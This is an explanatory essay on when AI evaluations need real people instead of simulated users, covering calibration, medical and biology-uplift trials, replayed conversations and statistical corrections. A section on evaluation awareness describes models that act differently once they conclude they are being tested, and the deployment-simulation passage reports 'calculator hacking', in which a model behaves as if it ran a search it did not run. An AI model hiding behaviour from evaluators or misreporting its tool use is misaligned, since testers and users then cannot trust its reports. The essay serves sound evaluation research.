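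With only five simulated runs per task, an agent that really succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task will be counted as a 0% task. When people try it, the agent succeeds about 20% of the time, so the simulation seems to have been too pessimistic. The simulation can't look too optimistic on 0% tasks, because success with people can't be lower than 0%. Likewise, it can only look too optimistic on tasks counted as 100%.

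Suppose that the simulated customers were perfect, so that each task had the same true success rate with them as with people, and that these true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with *k* successes in five runs would then have an expected true rate of

(k + 1) / 7

With people, the agent's success rates at the six levels would be about 14%, 29%, 43%, 57%, 71% and 86%, instead of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. With equal numbers of conversations at each level, the calibration error would be about 8.6 points, even though the simulator had no faults. Sorting could thus account for roughly 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks, or nearer 19 if the tasks were mostly easy to begin with, as the agent's average of about 68% on the full set suggests.

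It would not explain the moderate tasks in the same way. Perfect simulation would give about 57% at the 60% level, but the result with people was 39.0%. That figure comes from only three tasks, however. Under the same assumptions, the average true rate of three such tasks would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so a shortfall of 18 points is unusual but not extraordinary, especially since one could have appeared at any of six levels.

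In the same study, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level when the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the tasks again. On the assumptions above, about 11 would be expected to move even if the five runs were repeated with the same prompt. The result therefore shows that the levels were unstable, but it is weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that difficulty depends on the prompt.

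Researchers can fix this problem by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring simulated success with a new set. More runs would also help. Zhou and colleagues sorted their tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators, which should give much steadier difficulty levels. Until someone repeats the analysis with separate runs, the claim that simulation is too pessimistic about hard tasks deserves less confidence than the claim that it is too optimistic on average.

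### Which people the simulation misrepresents

The differences between groups of people don't depend on the sorting, since everyone did tasks from the same pool with the same agent. Seshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap remained after they controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group took part.

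The study can't show that dialect caused the gap, because all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to anyone deciding whether to release the agent, and a single simulated customer would not have revealed it. The simulation was also less accurate for the group the agent served worse, with a calibration error of 20.3 compared with 11.7 for the other group.

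Nationality made less difference. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences were not statistically significant. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city improved calibration for India, worsened it for Kenya and left it about the same for Nigeria. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because there were so few tasks and the levels were so unstable.

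Simulation can also mislead a developer about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was more often the source of the problem (62.2%). A developer who studied only simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes with the shop's records and might never train it to detect when a customer has misunderstood.

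### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

Replacing people also removes their opinion of the service. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey, it rated the agent much more generously than the participants did. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, its score was 1.11 points higher. It also reported more willingness to use the agent again, but it judged whether the agent had completed the task slightly more strictly than people did.

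The results of the benchmark's automatic check also often differed from participants' judgments. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures. They thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those the check passed.

Either the people or the check could be wrong in these disagreements. A customer can't see the shop's database, so she may leave satisfied because the agent told her it had made a refund when it hadn't. Later audits of τ-bench also found problems with some of its tasks and answers. The customer is the best judge of whether the conversation was tiresome, but a tester should check the database to find out whether the refund was made.

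### Medical advice

In τ-bench, the agent does the work and the customer only has to explain what she wants. Someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms also has to understand the answer and decide what to do, and she can get either of these wrong.

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms at home. Participants had to name medical conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

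When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing the right action than people without a chatbot, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions.

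The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, depending on the model. That is well below 94.9%, partly because people left out information, as they did at the start of 16 of 30 sampled conversations. People then had to choose from the conditions the models suggested, an average of 2.21, of which about a third were correct. Their final answers were barely more accurate than the models' suggestions taken together.

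The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the patients, ten times for each scenario and model. The simulated patients did better than people on both questions:

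| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Real people using the chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone. Simulation showed part of this drop for naming conditions and none of it for choosing an action. A developer who relied on the simulation would have concluded that users choose actions about as well as the chatbot does.

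The simulation was poor at identifying which scenarios were hardest for people. Had it done this well, it could have been useful even if its scores were always too high. For choosing an action, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. The simulated patients also varied less than real ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

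These estimates are imprecise because they use only ten scenarios per model, and the true relationship could be somewhat stronger. The researchers also added the simulation after registering their study plan. The models date from 2024, and today's models would probably do better on their own, but that might not help their users, because the largest losses came after the models already had the knowledge. The participants also weren't ill, and fear or pain might make real patients more careful or less able to explain themselves.

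### When the system takes people to be unreal

All these comparisons treat the simulated person as the source of the error, but a system might also behave differently because it has concluded that no real person is there. This evaluation awareness could make it behave better, if it expects to be judged, or worse, if it sees no reason to avoid harming a program. A more lifelike script would help with this problem only if it also changed the system's belief about whether the person was real.

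Simulated customers leave clues that they are not people. In Zhou and colleagues' trial with GPT-5-mini, 59% of the simulated customer's messages contained a long dash, compared with 1.7% of the messages that people typed. Telling the model to act more like a person raised the simulated customer's share to 73%. Some simulators introduced themselves as customer service instead of playing the customer. The researchers did not test whether the agent detected these clues. If it did and changed its behaviour, that effect is already part of the difference between 63.6% and 77.8%.

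Whether an AI system thinks it is dealing with a real person seems unlikely to matter much for an ordinary refund, because its job is the same either way. It could matter a great deal in a test that gives the system an opportunity to blackmail, deceive or abandon someone. The tester wants to know what the system would do to a real person, and it may act differently if it thinks the person is simulated.

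One way to investigate is to read what the system writes as it works, then compare its behaviour in runs where it calls the situation real with its behaviour in runs where it calls it a test. This requires no new runs, but it shows only a correlation because the tester did not decide which runs fell into which group.

Suppose that a tester has two scenarios and runs each 100 times (all the figures are invented). The first is crude and offers little temptation. The system misbehaves in 10% of runs and calls it a test in 80%. The second is convincing and offers a strong temptation. The system misbehaves in 50% of runs and calls it a test in 20%. Within each scenario, what it says about the test has no connection with what it does. Put the runs together, and the system misbehaves in

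(8 + 10) / 100 = 18%

of the runs that it calls a test, and in

(2 + 40) / 100 = 42%

of those that it calls real. It looks as though believing in the people makes the system more than twice as dangerous, but the belief has done nothing.

Using a single scenario removes this problem but leaves others. When the system happens to reason for longer, it may be more likely both to mention testing and to find a harmless solution. It may also choose an action first and then call the situation real or unreal to justify it. Finally, its behaviour may not depend on what it writes.

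A better experiment would randomize whether the system believes it is talking to a person. The tester could use the same opening messages in every run, tell the system in a random half of the runs that they come from a customer and in the other half that they come from a program, and compare what it does next. If people and programs each wrote half the messages under each label, she could also separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the messages are written. She would still have to check that the system believed the label, since telling it that the customer is real might itself arouse suspicion.

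A test with real people can still contain signs that it is a test. The participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study were real, but their instructions had them begin by giving an email address such as "user.b63@example.com". The domain example.com is reserved for use in examples, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen it in thousands of examples.

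## Deciding whether a test needs people, and how many

Real participants make a test slower and more expensive, and the system may harm them. Whether a tester needs them depends mainly on what she wants to be able to claim afterwards. She can work through five questions in order:

1. What claim must the test support? She should write it as one sentence that names the system, its users and the expected result.
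2. Does the outcome lie in the system's output or in a person? Beliefs, skills and health lie in a person, so a claim about them needs participants, and she can go straight to question 5.
3. Does the person's behaviour affect the result? If it doesn't, fixed inputs are enough and nobody has to take part.
4. Has anyone checked a simulated person against this population? If so, and if the check covered the outcome in question, simulation can do most of the work. Otherwise she needs at least enough people to make the check.
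5. May she expose real people to this at all? If she may, she works out how many the claim requires. If not, she has to find a substitute and reduce the claim to what the substitute can support.

Exposure comes last because she can't weigh a risk to participants until she knows what their participation would add.

### From the claim to the need for people

A claim that a fault exists needs the least evidence. If a simulated customer gets a refund agent to reveal someone else's address, the agent has a fault, however little the simulated customer resembles a real one. A claim about how often the fault occurs, or that it never does, depends on who the real customers are and how they behave. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for behavioural science in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They accept simulated participants for exploratory work, such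 as choosing which experiment to run, but not as the only evidence for a conclusion about people.

A program can detect some outcomes, such as a refund recorded in a database or a password leaked in a transcript. But a simulated reader's response to a false news story is only a prediction of what human readers would believe. Dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations, so even a real participant won't show it in a single visit.

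Even when a test measures only the system's output, the user may influence that output. In a conversation, for example, what the user leaves out or misunderstands changes what the system does next. User behaviour has no effect when a model translates a fixed set of leaflets, though people may be needed to judge the translations.

The fourth question is the one testers are most likely to answer too generously, for example by treating agreement among several simulators as a check. Comparing simulators with each other cannot reveal an error they all share. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared real survey results with the answers six language models gave to 60 survey questions when responding as people from 12 countries. When the models' estimates of the share of people choosing an answer were averaged, the result was still wrong by a mean of 19.9 percentage points, and 58% of the variation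 in error was common to all six models.

Disagreement among simulators is more useful, because it can show where to use a limited number of human participants. Zerhoudi examined simulated estimates of how survey answers differ between pairs of countries, and counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly wrong by more than ten points. Of the estimates that the data could show to be valid or invalid, 63.7% were invalid. Setting aside the fifth of estimates with the most disagreement, as if for people to assess, reduced that share to 54.8%. Low disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee that an estimate is valid. The data showed about a quarter of all the remaining estimates to be invalid and could not settle another half. Simulated customers may do better or worse than these simulated survey answers.

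A check against people can also be too narrow. Hullman and colleagues report a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. A tester who checks her simulator only on effects she already knows about would miss these extra effects.

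### A refund agent

Suppose a company wants to claim that its agent handles at least 60% of refund requests correctly for its own customers. The database records the outcome, and the customer's behaviour affects it. Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators make an agent look better than it is with people. Seshadri and colleagues found simulation inaccurate even for American participants, whom they had expected it to match best. The company therefore can't assume that an unchecked simulator represents its customers. People acting as customers in a pretend shop risk little, so the company can recruit them.

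Testing should still start with simulation, which can find faults quickly. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank uses simulation to screen its customer-service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and these batches exposed failed calls to software tools and a faulty configuration before they reached customers. Tools that would change a customer's records return invented responses, so the simulation doesn't test delays, the bank's own systems or the effects of a completed action. Nubank also runs live evaluations and bases its release decisions on what happens to customers.

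The company may only want to know whether a new version of the agent is better than the old one. The simulator's errors may still distort this comparison, because they cancel out only if they affect both versions equally. Zerhoudi found that errors partly cancelled in comparisons between countries, but the average error fell only from 19.9 points to 16.6.

Simulated users also make it harder to compare two versions of an agent, because the version may affect who the user is. When a language model plays a customer, the details it makes up beyond its instructions may depend on what the agent says. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) therefore treats such a comparison as an observational study, in which the two groups may differ in more than the version they used. In one of its experiments, simulated users talked to an agent with a positive or negative bias about a book or film, and the researchers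 asked them about their income, education, religion and other traits so that they could adjust for differences. Randomly assigning real customers to the two versions would make that adjustment unnecessary, because the agent can't change who a customer was before they met.

### A chatbot for teenagers in crisis

For this chatbot, even the first question is hard to answer, because "safe" can mean several things. Business Standard reports that an Anthropic paper from November 2026 warns against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well, but a person in danger may need an empathetic reply and help reaching human support. The paper also recommends judging whole conversations and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate.

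A developer could make a claim about the chatbot's output, such as that its replies meet a standard written by clinicians, or about people, such as that teenagers who use it come to less harm. Even for the claim about output, the teenager's behaviour matters, since she may joke, test the chatbot, change the subject or stop answering.

Checking a simulated teenager would require records of real crisis conversations, which are very private and hard to obtain with proper consent. There is also reason to expect the simulation to be poor. Hullman and colleagues describe evidence that language models are less accurate about groups with little presence online, and that they can describe a group more as outsiders expect it to be than as its members describe themselves. A simulated teenager may therefore reflect an adult's idea of a teenager, and an adult actor's portrayal could have the same problem.

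The answer to the fifth question is no, at least for an untested chatbot and teenagers in crisis. A bad reply could contribute to a death, and no gain in accuracy justifies that risk when the developer hasn't looked for faults in other ways. Clinicians can instead write scenarios, actors can play them, and other clinicians can judge the replies. Teenagers not in crisis might be able to help with a smaller question, such as whether they understand a reply and can find the helpline number in it.

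A test with actors playing teenagers supports a much smaller claim. If reviewers find no dangerous replies in 500 acted conversations, they still can't rule out failure rates below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, because a chatbot with that rate would produce a clean result about 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In 100,000 real conversations, a 0.6% rate would mean 600 failures, and real teenagers might provoke more than actors do. The test provides no evidence that the chatbot reduces harm, and the developer shouldn't imply otherwise.

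### Help with laboratory work

Several AI developers and governments worry that a language model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. This is a claim about uplift, or how much access to the model adds to what people can already do. Uplift depends on the person's skill, so a test of the whole claim needs participants.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing people without AI, AI alone, and people with AI. The people without AI should have search engines and other ordinary tools, or the comparison will exaggerate what the AI adds. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything beyond passing on the model's answer. That condition is limited in laboratory work, because a chatbot can write a plan but can't handle cells.

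Nobody should ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so researchers need a safer task that uses similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on the safe task predict results on similar tasks, and suggest that they should explain more than 25% of the variation in those results. This threshold is low, since nearly three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which was run after ethics review and with written consent. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but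 no protocols or technical guidance. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus not known to cause disease.

Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of those with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Among single tasks, the difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059).

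Because so few people finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and some harm, although the estimated probability of a benefit was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. People with language models still got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps.

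A test of the model alone could not have shown any of this, because the result depended on whether novices noticed bad advice, asked useful follow-up questions and kept their cells alive. It also depended on the comparison group, and a benchmark can't show that more than half of untrained people can learn to grow cells from the internet. Leading models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks, but in the trial they often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Four in ten participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette.

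Expert predictions were also a poor substitute for testing with people. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants would complete the sequence with language models and 12% without them.

The trial used models from mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 arriving late in the trial. Developers have since released much stronger models, and users have had more practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out acquiring materials and combining the tasks into one project. It is good evidence that benchmark scores can overstate what novices achieve, but weak evidence about how much today's models would help them.

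Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would save time, but the prediction has to be fitted to past trials, and so few large ones are available that it would be based on little data. Hong and colleagues' result also gives reason to doubt that benchmarks track uplift closely.

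### Who can stand in for the intended users

When the tester can't recruit the intended users, or wants to delay doing so, she can choose among several substitutes.

| Substitute | What they add | What they lack | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Live reactions, including from characters whom the tester may not recruit | The real need, fear or illness | Looking for bad replies in high-risk conversations |
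| Staff | Quick access and good fault reports | Ignorance of how the system works, and independence from the employer | Early fault-finding |
| Crowd workers | Many strangers at short notice | A personal stake, and the same mix of people as the real users | Success rates on low-risk tasks, and checks on a simulator |
| Experts | Knowledge of whether an answer is right or dangerous | A novice's misunderstandings | Writing scenarios and judging output |
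| Recorded conversations | Real needs in users' own words | Any reaction to a new answer | Rates of bad replies in ordinary use |

The right participants depend on who will use the system. Staff are a poor stand-in for bank customers, but they are suitable for testing a tool that only staff will use. Experts are suitable if the claim being tested is about experts. They can reject wrong suggestions and ask better questions, so a good result with them may not carry over to novices.

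Crowd workers are often the practical choice, but testers can easily forget that they too are a substitute for the system's real users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists heavy reliance on convenience samples among the threats to applying a trial's results more widely. It recommends that researchers state which people, tasks, settings and systems their result covers. If a company tests its agent with crowd workers, it can claim the resulting success rate only for crowd workers and needs a further argument to apply it to its customers.

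### Replaying recorded conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, OpenAI's method for testing a new model on recorded conversations. The researchers take users' conversations with an existing model and remove identifying details. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for particular kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave once released. After release, they repeat the measurement on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

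The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. For comparison, they used OpenAI's standard tests, which covered only categories of forbidden content and used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of misbehaviour in those categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard tests. For changes that large across all tracked categories, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

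It predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

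Recordings have a clear advantage in limiting evaluation awareness. The researchers showed conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests, depending on the kind, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. For deployment simulation, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. These rates measure how recognisable each kind of test is to a model asked to look for tests. The researchers also counted how often GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, which happened in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate for deployment simulation was again close to the rate for real conversations.

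Recorded users can't react to the new model's answer. Suppose the old agent offered a real customer, Mei Davis, a refund, and she replied "yes, go ahead". If the new agent first asks which item matters more to her, the recording contains no answer. Testers can check whether that question was appropriate, but not whether she would understand it, lose patience or end up with the right refund. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated further turns, but they were counting bad replies, which can be identified from the model's output alone. For the chatbot for teenagers, replaying could show how often a new version gives a dangerous reply without exposing anyone new to it, but not whether the teenager then called the helpline.

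The recordings also cover only people who used the old system. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), presents it as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

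Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's recorded conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to its release. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, but were still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

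If the claim is about a success rate and the tester may recruit people, she can use a method called prediction-powered inference to combine results from many simulated users with results from a few real ones. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) describes the aim of such methods as reducing the number of people a study needs, without treating simulation as a perfect replacement.

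The tester runs the agent with simulated users on a large number of tasks. On a smaller random sample of similar tasks, she runs it once with a simulated user and once with a real person. Then she calculates

estimate = simulated mean + mean of (human result − simulated result) on the paired tasks

where each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second term measures how far the simulation is wrong on average and corrects for it.

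Suppose that the agent succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated runs (all the figures in this example are invented). The 200 paired tasks turn out like this:

| | Succeeds with the human | Fails with the human |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with the simulated user** | 114 | 26 |
| **Fails with the simulated user** | 2 | 58 |

The correction is (2 − 26) / 200 = −12 points, so the estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, comes from the variance of the paired differences and that of the simulated runs:

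variance of the differences = 28/200 − 0.12² = 0.1256

standard error = √(0.1256/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/10,000) ≈ 0.025

That standard error is about 2.5 points. The 200 human results alone also give 58%, but with a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42/200), or about 3.5 points. Without simulation, the tester would need about 375 people to reach 2.5 points, so the simulated runs saved her from recruiting about 175 more.

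Now suppose 44 tasks succeed only with the simulated user and 20 only with the human. The correction is still −12 points and the estimate is still 58%, but the variance of the differences rises to 64/200 − 0.12² = 0.3056, and the standard error rises to about 3.9 points. The tester would have done better to use the 200 human results alone.

The simulator has the same average bias in both cases, but in the second it is worse at identifying which tasks will fail with people. The two results match on 172 tasks in the first case and on only 136 in the second. Subtracting the simulated result removes whatever variation it shares with the human result, but adds the variation that it doesn't share:

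Var(human − simulated) = Var(human) + Var(simulated) − 2 × Cov(human, simulated)

With these success rates, the subtraction helps only if the correlation between the two results is above about 0.46. It therefore helps in the first case, where the correlation is 0.73, but not in the second, where it is 0.33.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve most of this problem by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

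estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean on all runs − simulated mean on the paired tasks)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight for a mean is

λ = Cov(human, simulated) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(simulated))

where *n* is the number of paired tasks and *N* the number of simulated runs. It comes to about 0.77 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. The standard errors fall to about 2.4 and 3.3 points, so even the poor simulator now helps slightly.

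Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the weighted method as essentially never worse than using the human sample alone. That holds for large samples, but with few people the tester can't estimate the weight accurately. *No Free Lunch* (2025) works out the condition for normally distributed results. In its simplest version, the method helps only if the correlation is stronger than

1 / √(n − 2)

The threshold is 0.07 with 200 people and 0.35 with ten, so the poor simulator would make an estimate from ten people worse. Successes and failures aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

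More simulated runs soon stop helping. With the best weight and unlimited runs, *n* people are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation. For the good simulator this limit is about 420 people, and for the poor one about 225. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to people's success across scenarios. A simulator like that would save almost nobody, however many times the tester ran it.

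The method corrects the simulator's bias but not bias in who took part. If the 200 people are crowd workers, the result is an estimate for crowd workers. The paired tasks must also come from the same mix as the simulated ones, and the tester mustn't use the same 200 human results both to improve the simulator and to correct it. A correction borrowed from another population removes only part of the error. When Zerhoudi measured the models' errors in seven countries and used them to correct estimates for five others, the average error fell from 19.4 points to 12.9.

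### How many people the claim requires

To measure a single success rate, the tester can start from the precision she needs. If the rate is near 58%, she needs about 375 people to estimate it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. With the good simulator, 200 are enough. If she wants separate results for four groups of customers, each to within ten points, then without simulation she needs about 95 people in each group. An overall correction can't replace these separate samples, because the simulator may be wrong by different amounts for different groups.

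Trials that compare people with and without AI usually need more participants, especially when success is rare. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group because they expected 18.8% to succeed without language models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were far lower, and the researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

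Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase, and to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If the starting rate is 6.6%, standard formulas give roughly 55 people per group for a fivefold increase and roughly 530 for a doubling.

They measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. They treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when only people with AI succeed, as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability. In a small trial, this warning can easily be false. With 20 people in each group and the success rates that Hong and colleagues observed, the chance of an infinite ratio is about one in six.

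Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm because they consider a missed danger worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the limit at 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require about 50% more people. The stricter limit makes sense for a developer who wants to advertise that her product improves people's work, but in a test for a possible danger it would make a real effect easier to miss.

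A non-significant result is not enough to show that a system adds little danger, because the trial may have been too small to detect an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend setting a limit in advance and testing whether the effect lies below it. In Hong and colleagues' planned comparison, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. For those novices and models, this is evidence against a fivefold increase, but a doubling remains quite possible.

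## At which stage to bring people in

Testers can bring people in before the simulation, after it, or in small numbers throughout. This choice determines what those people are exposed to and how much the testers can still change after seeing what they do.

### Three orders

Some programmes start and end with people. Early participants supply recordings or guide the system's first training, the tester builds simulated people from their behaviour, and new participants test the result. Carroll and colleagues worked this way in their cooking game, and Cannell's answer about simboxes begins similarly, with humans early on and observers later. This order suits tasks where nobody can specify in advance how people will behave, provided the early sessions are harmless. If people come in before the task is settled, their recordings may be of a task that has since changed, and any who meet the system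 itself will meet it at its worst. If they come in too late, the tester has already built the simulation on her own guesses about people, and the system has learned to suit those guesses.

When a failure could injure someone, engineers usually start with simulation and bring people in last. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes this sequence for equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. Alongside the simulations, engineers fly a few encounters, chosen so that the aircraft stay safely apart. These flights help to improve the system but can't show that it meets its safety requirements. Once the system is fairly mature, line pilots, who fly ordinary services, use it for an extended period in unscripted encounters, mainly to find out whether its alerts are acceptable in practice. Those pilots would be in danger if they relied on an immature system. But if they come in at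 the very end and find the alerts distracting, the engineers may have to change the design and repeat many of the simulations.

When the University of Oxford (2026) announced the medical study by Bean and colleagues, it argued that language models, like new medicines, need testing in the real world before deployment. It can also be tempting to stop before this last stage.

A tester can instead run small human checks at every stage. Whenever the system or the simulator changes substantially, a few people do what the simulated people have been doing, and she compares the results. This suits a system that changes every few weeks, because any single comparison soon goes out of date. Checks that start too early use up people's time on faults that a program could have found overnight. If checks come too late or too rarely, the simulation can drift from real behaviour unnoticed while developers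 keep tuning the system to it. Small groups will also miss most uncommon harms, and people who return for every check become practised and no longer resemble new users.

### Democratic AI: people, imitations, people

Researchers at DeepMind wanted an AI to design a way of sharing out money that people would vote for. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-player game. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back. In the main experiments, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received the same amount as each other, between 2 and 10. The players tried two rules for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use for the last four. Their winnings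 added to their pay.

More than 4,000 people played pilot versions. The researchers used these games to train virtual players, neural networks that predicted how many coins a person would contribute next. Pilot players tended to vote for the rule that paid them more relative to the coins they started with, so the virtual players voted that way too. Before relying on the networks, the researchers compared the networks' predictions with the choices of 384 other people, some of whom played with starting amounts missing from the training data.

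The AI then practised on the virtual players in more than 10 million simulated games, with 1,024 games in each of 10,000 rounds of training. People took 20 to 30 minutes to play 34 rounds of the game, so a single group of four would have needed over a century of continuous play to finish that many games. The virtual players also faced redistribution rules that no pilot player had seen, and only new people could show whether the virtual players responded realistically.

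In the main experiment, 2,508 new people compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares and 60.8% against payment in proportion to what each player put in. It won only 54.5% against a rule that paid people according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. Tests with virtual players had already identified that rule as the strongest rival, and the researchers had recruited extra people for the comparison. When the starting amounts were most unequal, voters showed no reliable preference between that rule and the AI's.

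A further experiment tested whether the early human data had been worth collecting. The researchers trained a second AI with "rational" players, which adjusted their contributions to earn more, and 736 new people compared the two AIs' rules. The AI trained on imitations of people won 57.2% of the votes. The second AI had learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, so the richest player stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. When all four players started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well, so the human recordings added little in that condition. The rational players still voted as the pilot players had, so the experiment did not test doing without human data altogether.

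Bringing people in early had drawbacks. Only about a third of the 4,809 pilot games in the training data used starting amounts that reappeared in the main experiments, and in nearly half of the games at least one player dropped out. These drawbacks were acceptable in a game where the worst outcome was a smaller bonus. Some of the pilot games used earlier versions of the AI's rule, so people and simulation alternated more than the outline suggests.

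### AMIE: simulated patients, actors, patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that asks people about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMIE's first patients were AI programs. AMIE interviewed an AI patient, revised its side of the conversation with the help of an automated critic, and then trained on the improved conversations.

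AMIE performed well with simulated patients of many different personalities, but its diagnoses were worse for those with low English literacy. Results like this should influence whom a tester recruits later.

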